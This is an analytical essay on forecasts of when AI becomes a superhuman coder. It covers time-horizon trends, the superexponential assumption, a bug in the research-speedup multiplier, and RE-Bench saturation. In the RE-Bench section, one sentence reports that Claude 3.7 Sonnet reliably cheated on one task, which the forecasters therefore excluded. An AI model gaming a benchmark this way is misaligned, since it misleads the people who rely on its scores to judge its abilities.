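But doing better than people does not guarantee an 80% success rate. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave the example of a kind of task that only one person in 10,000 can do, and that takes that person an hour. METR bases task lengths on successful attempts, so these would count as one-hour tasks. An AI that completes 30% of them is far better than people are, but its 50% horizon on those tasks is under an hour. Lifland agreed, and preferred a definition that picks a suitable person and assumes they would finish eventually, if necessary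 by trying every possible approach. The argument for an infinite horizon is stronger on his definition, but the forecast extends a trend based on METR's definition.

#### Coders working a hundred times faster

To test the idea, Lifland imagined a company's own coders working 100 times as fast. If a given coder always took the same time over a given task, the faster version would never miss a deadline, and the horizon would be infinite. Luck complicates this, because even a fast coder sometimes goes down a hopeless path. Suppose an ordinary coder has a chance *p* of success, and the faster one can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success. The chance that at least one attempt works is

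$$1-(1-p)^{100}$$

which is above 80% as long as *p* is at least 1.6%. With a millionfold speedup, a chance of 1.6 in a million would be enough. Lifland expected superintelligence to resemble the millionfold case eventually, and the exercise made him more confident that horizons will become infinite.

The result depends on *p* not approaching zero as tasks get longer. Suppose instead that a coder's chance of success halves with every year that a project lasts. A hundredfold speedup then gives an 80% horizon of about 6 years, and a millionfold speedup gives only about 19. Extra speed would lengthen the horizon but never make it infinite. The result also assumes that attempts are independent, which is optimistic because a coder who misunderstands what the users want will probably do so in all 100 attempts. A coder also can't always recognise success. Redwood Research found that AIs manage far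 longer tasks when results are easy to check, which suggests that this matters a lot.

#### Do mistakes accumulate?

The underlying question is whether mistakes pile up over a long task. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) treats long tasks as sequences of steps. In the simplest version of the model, any failed step ruins the task, so an AI that gets 99% of steps right has an 80% chance of completing 22 steps. If it halves its error rate, it has the same chance of completing 44. Each further doubling of the horizon requires halving the error rate again, and an infinite horizon would require an AI that never makes a mistake.

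People make mistakes constantly and still finish long projects, because they notice and repair most of them. If an AI's time horizon is inversely proportional to the share of its mistakes that it misses, then going from catching 80% of them to catching 90% doubles the horizon, because half as many get through. Going from 90% to 95% doubles it again, as does going from 95% to 97.5%. If the share it catches rises at a steady rate, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the horizon becomes infinite when the share reaches 100%. But if the share it misses halves at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at regular intervals, which is ordinary exponential growth. Nobody has measured how this skill improves, so either curve is possible.

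#### When would the curve bend?

Even if AI's time horizon is certain to become infinite, its growth could look nearly exponential until shortly before that point. The AI Futures Project accepted this possibility, but its best guess was that the acceleration would become visible earlier, without such an abrupt change.

Lifland expects a widening gap between the 50% and 80% horizons as a warning sign, because the success rate of AIs should fall less steeply with task length as they get better at long tasks. In his AXRP interview he said this was perhaps not happening yet. Ududec's finding that the 50% and 80% success rates scale in the same way also suggests that it isn't. The sign's absence does not refute Lifland's theory, which concerns later stages, but it weakens the case that the curve is already bending at 15 minutes.

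Filan asked why 2027 was a more reasonable year for an infinite time horizon than 2053. Lifland said the shape of the curve is very hard to set, and called this one of the two big limitations of forecasting from time horizons. The other is disagreement about the horizon required. A forecaster with different intuitions could move the date to 2045 and still fit past data. Lifland thought this kind of problem was unavoidable until people agree on a trend to extrapolate.

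### Skills that carry over to longer tasks

A second argument, about the route to an infinite horizon, gives some reason to expect acceleration earlier. Lifland and Jurkovic originally based it on human experience. They thought that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They also guessed that going from a week to a year might be about half as hard as going from an hour to a week.

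titotal checked the second guess against the rule. Each of those spans contains about six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so the guess does match a 10% reduction per doubling. But titotal doubted that it was true even of people. An amateur with good tutorials might get through a week-long job, while a year-long job calls for somebody with years of experience. The difference could be greater for AI, which learns from huge numbers of examples, because examples of short tasks are far more plentiful. titotal added that this was not a judgement from inside an AI company, and asked for an actual measurement of difficulty.

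Lifland and Jurkovic had raised a similar doubt themselves. AIs had so far narrowed the gap with people more through knowledge than through general reasoning, so what is true of people might not be true of AIs.

The AI Futures Project set out the argument more fully in December. It divides the skills that a task requires, very roughly, into specialised knowledge and "long-horizon agency". Somebody doing a task that lasts months breaks it into parts, tries one, and then moves on, tries again or changes the plan. This takes good planning, a sense of which directions are promising and the ability to notice mistakes, and each part requires the same skills. Getting from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly means learning many unrelated pieces of knowledge, while getting from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly means planning and correcting slightly better, which helps with almost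 every long task.

This argument is plausible at the extremes but weaker over the range that decides the forecast, from minutes to a few years. Within the range METR has measured, Nguyen and Fithian found that a later tenfold increase in task length was harder than an earlier one. Shared skills could also be slow and expensive to learn, because an AI company can give a system millions of attempts at a ten-minute task but cannot easily do the same with a year-long task.

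The formula also implies something quite extreme near its end. With the median inputs, the horizon goes from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks. A company would add little computing power, data or staff in that time. Anyone who accepts the curve that far has to believe that the longer tasks require almost nothing that the AI hasn't already learned. (Neither forecaster's median threshold requires following the curve to that point.)

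### What the recent speed-up can show

Lifland and Jurkovic also cited the faster growth since 2024 and METR's suggestion that new training on long sequences of actions might explain it. titotal replied that such training might equally have moved the trend onto a faster exponential, if the gains lasted at all. A speed-up is weak evidence that each doubling will keep taking 10% less time than the last. In December the AI Futures Project agreed that the speed-up was not strong evidence and said it relied on the conceptual arguments instead.

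The faster pace has at least lasted beyond those first few data points. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the doubling time on METR's updated set of tasks was 196 days over 2019–2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). The longer period includes the recent years, so growth before 2023 must have been slower than the 196-day figure suggests, and the trend has clearly sped up. But the paper then treats 131 days as a constant doubling time, which describes the same data without requiring each doubling to take less time than the last.

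The two readings are almost impossible to tell apart over a short period. Three doublings take 13.5 months at a fixed 4.5 months each, and 12.2 months if each is 10% shorter than the last. One noisy result from METR could hide a difference of that size. After five doublings the gap is still only about four months. METR's tasks may not distinguish the two readings later either, because Lifland considered them close to exhausted as a test of the best AIs by the time of his AXRP interview. Any acceleration that appears could also come from AI already helping with research, which the model counts separately.

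The forecasters dropped one of their empirical arguments for superexponential growth, which was that companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after training them. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after the main part of its training, and xAI's Grok 3 after about a month.

titotal showed that it points the other way. METR dates each model by its public release. Suppose two models came out 24 months apart, the earlier one seven months after its training and the later one a single month after. The companies finished them 30 months apart, so the same improvement took longer than the release dates suggest. Shrinking delays make recent growth look faster than it was. (titotal cautioned that GPT-4 probably improved during its seven months, and that the effect on the curve's shape depends on exactly how the delays changed.) Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

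### A later start for the effect

In May 2025 Lifland changed the simulation so that a run can become superexponential partway through, which is more likely as the time horizon grows. Before that, each run was either superexponential from the beginning or never. The share of time-horizon-extension runs that start out superexponential fell from 45% to 25%, but the probability rises above 45% at long horizons. This fits the arguments better, since both are about AIs that can already do long tasks.

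According to Lifland and Jurkovic's page, the change made Lifland's median for this model five months later. In benchmarks-and-gaps it made the median about a month earlier, because that model starts extrapolating from a longer horizon, where the new schedule gives a higher probability that doubling times shrink. Lifland also let the rate at which doubling times shrink vary between runs, which made the median about a month later in each model.

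The forecast depends on the horizon at which doublings start getting shorter. Suppose the horizon doubles every 4.5 months until it reaches one 40-hour week, and each doubling after that takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then reaches Lifland's threshold of 20,000 hours after 60 months, compared with 37 if the shrinking starts at once and 73 if it never starts. It reaches Jurkovic's threshold of 240 hours after 44 months, almost the same as with no shrinking, because few doublings remain after the first week. The shrinking therefore brings a low threshold noticeably closer only if doublings are already getting easier at horizons of minutes and hours, where the arguments for this are weakest.

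### Choosing how fast doublings get easier

The AI Futures Project now describes the rule with a "doubling difficulty growth factor", *d*, which is the ratio of each doubling's difficulty to that of the one before. It equals 1 − α, so the original rule has *d* = 0.9. A value of 1 gives exponential growth and a value above 1 gives subexponential growth. The newer work measures difficulty in effective compute instead of time. If effective compute grows steadily, the two measures are equivalent, and the earlier formula shows how strongly the result depends on *d*. The table again assumes a 15-minute starting time horizon and a first doubling of 4.5 months.

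| *d* | Months to 240 hours | Months to 20,000 hours | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.90 | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.92 | 32 | 42 | 56 |
| 0.95 | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 43 | 68 | 450 |
| 1.00 | 45 | 73 | never |

The row for 0.99 shows that superexponential growth can be close to exponential in practice. The horizon still becomes infinite, but only after more than 37 years, and the dates for a superhuman coder are within six months of the exponential ones. Lifland made the same point about his later forecast, saying that the 90% he gives to superexponential growth covers a wide range of values, including some that are barely superexponential.

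To choose a value for *d*, Lifland estimated how much harder some jumps are than others before working out what his answers would imply for *d*. Comparing the jump from 1 to 4 hours with the jump from 1 to 4 weeks implied a *d* of about 0.93, while comparing the jump from 1 to 4 weeks with the jump from 1 to 4 years implied about 0.7. A *d* of 0.7 would make going from one year to four only about a seventh as hard as going from one week to four.

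No single value fits both comparisons. Lifland concluded that the formula is too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. Based on his own programming experience, he expected substantial acceleration to begin at horizons between weeks and months, because a four-month project involves much more planning and correction than a one-month project does. With *d* at 0.9 throughout, the doubling time has already fallen from 4.5 months to about 2 months by the time the horizon reaches one week.

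For Lifland's own threshold, the errors at the two ends happen to roughly cancel. If *d* is 0.93 up to one week and 0.7 after that, the horizon reaches 20,000 hours in about 35 months, against 37 under the original rule. The original date could therefore be about right by his estimates even though the path is wrong. But that result would depend mostly on his intuition about week-long and year-long projects, which he did not consider strong evidence. The AI Futures Project thought that 0.7 was too aggressive compared with other trends and fitted the past poorly.

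Lifland tried other functions, but found none that matched his intuitions better and was about as simple. For the next model he kept the same form but replaced the original value of *d*, 0.90, with a range whose median is 0.92. The new median is still a judgement, and he said he was very open to changing it. In the simple formula, moving from 0.90 to 0.92 delays the forecast by two to five months, depending on whose threshold is used.

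### If doublings do not get easier

Without the assumption that each doubling takes less time, an early date is less likely but still possible. Soon after titotal's critique appeared, Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the updated models gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. They wrote that someone who rejects built-in superexponential growth but accepts the other assumptions should still put the chance above 10%. Those figures came from code that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research, an error the forecasters later corrected, so the chance without the assumption is probably lower than they thought.

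The rule also matters much less in benchmarks-and-gaps, where the time horizon accounts for only part of the wait.

Without the assumption that each doubling takes less time, a forecast of 2027 needs another basis. March 2025 to the end of 2027 is 33 months, and the adjustments for speed, cost and unreleased models take up about three. The horizon would reach Jurkovic's threshold in the remaining 30 months if it doubled every three months, which is within the forecasters' interval. Reaching Lifland's threshold would require a doubling every 1.8 months, which is shorter than the interval's lower bound. To forecast 2027 with his threshold, someone would have to assume that AI helps a great deal with the research.

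## How AI help with research was assumed to speed up progress

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI would speed up the research that produces better AI, and that the speedup would grow as the superhuman coder got closer. They assumed this in every run of their simulation, including the runs they called exponential. With Lifland's median inputs, the speedup cuts the wait for a superhuman coder almost in half.

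When titotal removed the speedups from Lifland's version of benchmarks-and-gaps, the median date was four years later than with them, but the most likely date hardly changed. The speedups save little time in runs that need little further progress, so they matter most in the slower runs. Another reader who ran the code without the speedups got March 2031, a little over two years after the published median.

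### The AI R&D progress multiplier

The AI R&D progress multiplier is how many times faster a company's algorithms improve with AI help than without it. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the companion forecast of what happens after a superhuman coder arrives, defines the multiplier by comparing two versions of the leading company, only one of which uses AI in its research. Neither may train its systems with significantly more computing power. If the version with AI achieves in one week what takes the other five, the multiplier is 5.

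Jurkovic guessed that chatbots and coding assistants were already making algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster, which gives a median multiplier of about 1.1. Lifland's median estimate of the multiplier once a superhuman coder exists was 8.5, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 40. Jurkovic's was 5.5, with an interval of 2 to 20.

A superhuman coder works at least 30 times as fast as any engineer. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that coding as a whole would go about 100 times as fast, because the company would also have more coders and better ones. Research would speed up less, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Most of the gain in research speed would come from using computing power better.

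Today, a team that received all of a company's computing power instead of a fifth might work only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while people wrote the next experiment. If the code were ready almost at once, the team could work about five times as fast, and the company could put all its computing power behind its best project for a while. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this flexibility would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Running smaller experiments would add a factor of 1.2 to 2, as would catching bugs and stopping failed experiments early. More elaborate experiments would add a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. But copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which might reduce the gain by up to 20%. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied these ranges together, got about 5.8, and settled on 5.

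Every factor in that product is a guess, and slight optimism in each compounds. When Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same method for an AI that does all of AI research, they got a multiplier of 417. They thought this was too high and chose 25, which agreed with estimates based on small surveys of researchers. They acknowledged that the implausible result was also a reason to lower the coder's figure.

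Lifland's 8.5 also looks high beside one of those surveys. It asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of everyone at their company, each working 30 times as fast. On average they expected overall AI progress to be about five times as fast, which Kokotajlo and Lifland took to mean about ten times for algorithms alone. Lifland's figure is nearly as high, yet a superhuman coder only has to write code. (The comparison is imperfect, because a superhuman coder matches the company's best engineer, while the imagined copies are only as good as the originals.)

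Some critics of large multipliers cite Amdahl's law to argue that if AI cannot speed up a task that takes a tenth of researchers' time, research can go at most ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could also change which experiments people run. An AI that chose experiments three times as valuable would triple the rate of progress even if each experiment took as long as before. This is a good answer for an AI that is a skilled researcher, but a superhuman coder may be no better than people at choosing experiments. Its multiplier depends on how far plentiful code can make up for limited computing power, which nobody had measured.

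### Counting progress in 2024-months

The simulation first calculates how long a run would take without further AI help, using the doubling times and required horizon for that run. The answer is in "2024-months", or months of progress at the 2024 pace. AI help speeds up only the half of that progress that comes from algorithms, so the total speed is the average of the multiplier *m* and 1:

$$v = \frac{m+1}{2}$$

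With a multiplier of 8.5, for example, AI progress as a whole goes 4.75 times as fast as in 2024. Between the start of a run and the arrival of the superhuman coder, the code raises the multiplier according to the share of the work already done:

$$m = m_0\left(\frac{m_{\text{SC}}}{m_0}\right)^{p/P}$$

Here *m*₀ is the multiplier today, *m*<sub>SC</sub> is the multiplier at the superhuman coder, *p* is the progress made so far and *P* is the progress the run requires. The code simulates one day at a time. On the first day the multiplier is 1.1 and the total speed is 1.05, so the company makes 1.05 days' worth of progress. That raises *p* slightly, which makes the next day's speed slightly higher. The loop repeats until *p* reaches *P*, and the forecast wait is the number of days simulated.

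titotal therefore objected to calling any of these runs exponential. The time horizon in an "exponential" run doubles after a fixed number of 2024-months, but each 2024-month takes less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project later added a note that the label applies before AI's help with research. In the runs where each doubling also needs less progress than the last, the two effects compound. With Jurkovic's median inputs, titotal found that such a run reaches Jurkovic's required horizon in mid-2026 and Lifland's by the end of that year.

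Peter Johnson, a reader who examined the code soon after its publication, thought the available evidence could not support both AI help with research and shrinking doubling times. The modelled AI help would by itself explain the recent speed-up in METR's data, so Johnson argued that citing the speed-up as evidence for shrinking doubling times counted it twice.

### The error in the multiplier

titotal found a problem with the formula by running the loop backwards. The simulation starts in 2025, but nothing in the equations makes that year special, so they should also give sensible values for the past. Instead they gave a speedup factor of about 0.6 for 2022. Taken literally, that means AI tools were slowing research down, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that they made it 3% to 30% faster.

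The forecasters had entered a present multiplier of 1.1 to reflect that estimate, but the formula lets the multiplier fall below 1 for earlier dates. The further back it is applied, the closer the multiplier gets to zero and the total speed to one half. titotal calculated that for the same formula to give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the multiplier would have to be only 1.17 when the superhuman coder arrives.

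Lifland and Kokotajlo did not look closely at this objection when they first replied to titotal, and said that the speedups seemed intuitively reasonable. By December 2025 the AI Futures Project had traced the problem to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the multiplier minus 1, which is the speedup itself. He thought that going from a 10% speedup to 20% was about as hard as going from 100% to 200%. The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead. The intended formula was

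$$m = 1 + (m_0-1)\left(\frac{m_{\text{SC}}-1}{m_0-1}\right)^{p/P}$$

Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code gave a multiplier of 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^0.5, or 3.06. The intended formula gives 1 + (0.1 × 7.5)^0.5, or 1.87. Total speed was therefore 2.03 times the 2024 pace instead of 1.43 times. The original code stores each multiplier with the 1 already subtracted, which suggests that Lifland planned to interpolate it in that form.

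Both formulas start at 1.1 and end at 8.5, so checking only those values would not have revealed the error. The table follows a run that requires 60 2024-months, roughly the median in Lifland's version of time-horizon-extension. It leaves out the slower growth that the forecasters expected later in the decade.

| Share of progress made | Multiplier in the code | Intended multiplier | Months elapsed in the code | Months elapsed as intended |
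|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 | 12 | 14 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 | 21 | 26 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 | 27 | 34 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 | 31 | 39 |

Without AI help, the same run would take 60 months. The intended formula shortens it by about 21 months, and the bug shortened it by almost 8 more. According to a correction on Lifland and Jurkovic's page, the bug made the median in the full simulation about nine months too early.

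#### Does the corrected formula fit the past?

The corrected multiplier approaches 1 further back in time, as it should. To test it, the AI Futures Project collected estimates of past multipliers from six people, including Lifland, Kokotajlo and Jurkovic, before looking at what the formula implied. Their combined estimate was 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.0008 for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. The formula gives about 1.001 for GPT-3. The project judged that the overall fit was within the uncertainty of the estimates.

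This test rules out the original error but does little to support the forecast. The six people were guessing, most of them were from the same group, and any formula that rises from 1 to 1.09 will pass close to guesses in that range. The future multipliers depend on differences too small for anyone to judge. If the speedup keeps growing at the rate implied by the estimates for GPT-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the multiplier reaches roughly 14 after another 60 months. If the six had estimated 1.002 for GPT-3 instead of 1.0008, it would reach only about 6.

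The AI Futures Project also found a smaller inconsistency in the starting value. The simulation applied the 1.1 multiplier to the 2024 pace of research, but the group estimated that AI was already speeding up research by 3% to 8% during 2024, so the increase since then was less than 10%.

### Slower growth from 2028

The simulation also halves the growth of computing power from 2029, which changes the 1 in the average to 0.5. Starting in about 2028, it halves the progress that comes from human researchers, because Lifland and Jurkovic expected hiring to slow if no superhuman coder had arrived by then.

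The effect of that second change depends on how people and AIs work together. If AI multiplies what each researcher achieves, halving the human contribution halves all algorithmic progress. If AIs work independently of people, only the lost human work disappears. The code takes the geometric mean of the two results. For example, a multiplier of 3 becomes 1.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so the code uses 1.94. Combined with the slower growth in computing power, that gives a total speed of 1.22 instead of 2.

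The slowdown delays a run more if AI is still giving little help by 2029. With a multiplier of 1.1, total speed falls from 1.05 to about 0.54, so the remaining progress takes almost twice as long. This lengthens the tail of late dates and makes the years just before the slowdown stand out as the most likely.

Lifland described the halved rates as quick guesses and did not think they affected the median much. One reader argued that funding was more likely to collapse than to slow down, because investors would not keep covering such large losses. On that view, a superhuman coder that just missed the current boom might not arrive until the mid-2030s or later. Lifland expected funding to change less sharply, since an AI close to the milestone should earn enough to keep some investment coming.

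### Diminishing returns and the May 2025 revision

In the April version, doubling the multiplier always doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, regardless of how much research had already been done. Johnson objected that the speedups did not reflect limits on AI labour or on the chips needed for experiments. Lifland revised both models in May 2025 and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes, though Johnson did not necessarily endorse them.

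The biggest change was to model diminishing returns. The revised simulation combines labour and computing power into a measure of research effort and keeps a running total. Each doubling of the total produces the same amount of progress, an assumption Lifland took from the researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff.

Suppose researchers have put in 8 years' worth of effort at their current pace. Doubling that total requires another 8 years' worth, the next doubling 16, and the third 32. If AI makes their effort four times as productive, these three steps take 2, 4 and 8 years. Under the April rule, each would have taken 2 years. AI help still brings progress forward, but a single jump in productivity no longer raises the speed of progress permanently, because effort has to keep growing to sustain it.

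Lifland ran 5,000 simulations to measure the effect of each change on his medians. In the table below, a plus sign means a later date.

| Change in May 2025 | Time-horizon-extension (months) | Benchmarks-and-gaps (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | +13 | +8 |
| Shrinking doublings more likely at longer time horizons | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
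| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New schedule for growth in human labour | 0 | +4 |
| New schedule for growth in computing power | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shrink | +1 | +1 |
| All changes together | +18 | +15 |

The separate effects do not add up exactly to the totals, partly because each is accurate only to within a month or two. Raising software's share brings the date forward because AI help applies only to software. The new schedules for labour and computing power delay the date only in benchmarks-and-gaps, probably because its median was more than a year later and more of its runs were still going when growth slowed.

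With all the changes, Lifland's median for time-horizon-extension moved from August 2027 to February 2029, with an 80% interval of April 2026 to 2052. His median for benchmarks-and-gaps moved from December 2028 to March 2030, with an 80% interval of February 2026 to 2095. The most likely years changed less. The mode became 2027 in time-horizon-extension, and 2028 became about as likely as 2027 in benchmarks-and-gaps.

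titotal was not reassured. The revision added several equations and parameters that Lifland had not yet explained, and nobody had compared the new version with historical data. titotal thought that a more complicated model is often a worse one when data are sparse and noisy. The AI Futures Project agreed that simplicity is valuable, but answered that it would otherwise have to adjust for the missing factors by intuition, which would be harder for others to inspect. The complaint about documentation was fair. Diminishing returns were still worth adding, because leaving them out also involves a strong assumption, namely that ideas never get harder to find.

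### The combined effect of the corrections

The May revision still contained the bug in the multiplier. When the AI Futures Project fixed it, Lifland's median for time-horizon-extension moved to November 2029, 27 months after the original August 2027. The May changes account for about 18 of those months and the bug for the other nine. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

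The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for their criticisms. It called a shift of this size normal in a young field and noted that 30% is still a substantial probability. But the correction lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from above 50% to well below it. The corrected median is also close to 2030, which was Lifland's all-things-considered median in April 2025.

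The forecasters later lowered their expectations of how much AI would help with research. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the replacement model published that December predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. A significant part of the difference came from assuming smaller speedups before coding is fully automated.

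## From a saturated benchmark to real engineering work

Benchmarks-and-gaps, the model Lifland trusted more, estimates when an AI will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between such an AI and a superhuman coder.

### Matching the best human on RE-Bench

In each RE-Bench task, a person or AI tries to improve working code. METR scores the starting code 0 and an expert's reference solution 1, and higher scores are possible. The people METR tested had a median score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In April 2025 the best AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 using Best-of-K, in which an AI makes several attempts and the best one counts.

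Lifland and Jurkovic used five of RE-Bench's seven tasks. They left out one that an AI could pass by luck if it tried often enough, and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. They counted the benchmark as "saturated" once an AI averages 1.5 on the remaining five without costing more than a person. About 5% of human attempts score that high, and the forecasters estimated that the best human expert would average about 1.5 with eight hours for each task.

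To date this event, they fitted a logistic curve to the record scores so far. Benchmark scores often follow such a curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they near a ceiling:

$$s(t) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Here *s* is the best score at time *t*, *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets how steep the curve is, and *t*₀ is the date when the score reaches half of *L*. The forecasters assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and fitted *k* and *t*₀. The fitted curve reached 1.5 in 2026. They said moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed that date by only about half a year.

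titotal let a fitting algorithm choose the ceiling as well, and the resulting curve levelled off close to the scores AIs had already achieved. titotal didn't believe this result. The point was that the early part of a logistic curve contains almost no information about where it will end, so the assumed ceiling was doing most of the work. The forecasters had tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25, all comfortably above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached saturation at all.

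Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that a ceiling of about 0.5 makes no sense when the reference solutions already score 1 and experts know that higher scores are possible. They thought an informed guess was better than no fit. They were right to reject the free fit, but a ceiling of 2.0 was still generous. On their own page, Lifland and Jurkovic average the estimated ceilings of the seven tasks and get 1.67. With that ceiling, a curve of the same steepness takes about 40% longer to climb from 0.6 to 1.5.

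titotal then looked through the code and found that the simulation doesn't use the curve. Each run draws its saturation date from a range that the forecasters chose themselves. Lifland and FutureSearch used September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic used August 2025 to November 2026. These ranges imply medians near the end of 2026 and the end of 2025 respectively. titotal at first accused the forecasters of leaving the ranges out of their write-up, then found them in a table and apologised, but still thought that most readers would assume the curve fed into the results.

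Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that they should have explained this better. They defended the practice itself, arguing that forecasters should adjust for information the curve leaves out, such as the fact that METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. Such adjustments are reasonable in principle, but the fit's 80% interval ended in early 2027 and Lifland's ended four years later, so the curve can have been little more than a rough starting point.

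#### Does the model need RE-Bench?

titotal also asked why the model includes this stage at all. After jumping to the saturation date, the simulation needs a time horizon and a doubling time for that date, and the forecasters had to guess both. METR had already measured both for the present.

The guesses also fit poorly with the horizons of existing models. Lifland's median guesses were a horizon of about 2.7 hours at saturation and a doubling time of about three months. At that pace, the horizon would have been 15 minutes only ten months before saturation, around the beginning of 2026, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 15 minutes a year earlier. titotal compared the result to AI progress freezing for two years and then starting again.

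Part of the mismatch comes from different definitions. This model measures task length by how long top experts take, while METR timed people who were competent but usually slower. An AI with a 2.7-hour horizon based on experts' times would therefore have a longer one by METR's measure. Lifland and Jurkovic did not explain the difference on their page until December 2025.

Lifland and Kokotajlo liked titotal's analysis and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. They had included it partly because they designed an earlier version of the model before METR published its work on time horizons.

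### RE-Bench scores since the forecast

Scores rose quickly after April 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a best score of 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 a year later, the latter from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. The median prediction among 421 participants in a forecasting survey was 1.1. Lifland and Jurkovic had mentioned another forecast, in which AI would reach a score of 1 only in 2027, and had correctly said that it was probably too conservative.

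In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported an average of 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. (The 1.04 is lower than Epoch AI's figure for the same model, perhaps because the two figures cover different tasks.) On one task, the newer model cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the expert's solution.

These averages may slightly overstate AI's ability by Lifland and Jurkovic's standard. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the Scaling Law Experiment as one of the two tasks on which Gemini 3 Pro improved most. The forecasters had excluded that task because an AI could succeed at it by luck.

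A logistic curve through scores of 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.27 in February 2026 reaches 1.5 in July 2026 if the ceiling is 2.0, and in October if it is 1.67. The trend is crude because it uses only two points, from different companies' tests, but both dates agree with the original fit. Both are a few months earlier than Lifland's median and at least half a year later than Jurkovic's.

Pass rates based on METR's run logs show an even sharper rise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* reports rates of 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. METR bases the pass mark on the average score of its human experts, so a pass requires a score much lower than 1.5. The rates also vary strangely between models of similar age, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex reaches only 25%.

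By late 2026 the best AIs were beating expert solutions on a much wider range of such problems. In *REE*, Xuan (2026) gave AI agents up to 12 hours to improve working solutions to 100 research problems from 23 scientific fields. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the established expert solution on 86% of them, and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. On average both passed the expert solution within two hours, mostly by adapting or combining known methods.

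So AI probably reached the best human level on RE-Bench in 2026, about when the curve had predicted. None of these results directly shows an average score of 1.5, or that the AI cost no more than a person. But the first part of the model has held up well, and the date of a superhuman coder now depends on the second part.

### The seven gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic attached a milestone to each gap. Every milestone includes the ones before it, so AI has to pass them in order. The table gives each forecaster's median in months of progress at the 2024 pace, with the 80% interval in brackets. Two FutureSearch forecasters supplied the figures in the last column.

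| Gap | What the AI must now be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects that change up to 10,000 lines of code, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 (1 to 125) | 12.7 (1.7 to 48) |
| Engineering complexity | Changes of over 20,000 lines, in files totalling over 500,000 | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 (2.4 to 33.9) |
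| Feedback loops | The same work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 18.3 (1.7 to 58) |
| Parallel projects | Separate projects whose codebases have to work together | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 (0.5 to 3) | 2 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Specialization | The exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 2) | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 (1 to 36) | 13.5 (4.5 to 36) |
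| Unknowns | Anything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 14.7 (2 to 58.8) |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

#### Time horizon

Lifland guessed that an AI averaging 1.5 on RE-Bench would do better than the best human on about 60% of eight-hour tasks. METR's data suggested that the AI's 80% time horizon would then be about 3.5 times shorter than eight hours. The target horizon ranged from 8 to 1,000 hours, with a median of about 90. Going from 2.7 hours to 90 takes five doublings, or 15 months at three months per doubling. The simulated medians are slightly higher.

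Lifland and Jurkovic used the same target here, although their required horizons in the other model differed by a factor of more than 80. titotal found this odd, but it makes more sense if the target is only an intermediate step. Lifland and Jurkovic did expect the horizon to keep growing, to about six months of work, while AI closed the other gaps. titotal's objection to the three-month doubling time was stronger. The forecasters had shortened the doubling time partly because doublings might be speeding up by then, but the simulation used the shorter time even in runs where doubling times were supposed to stay constant.

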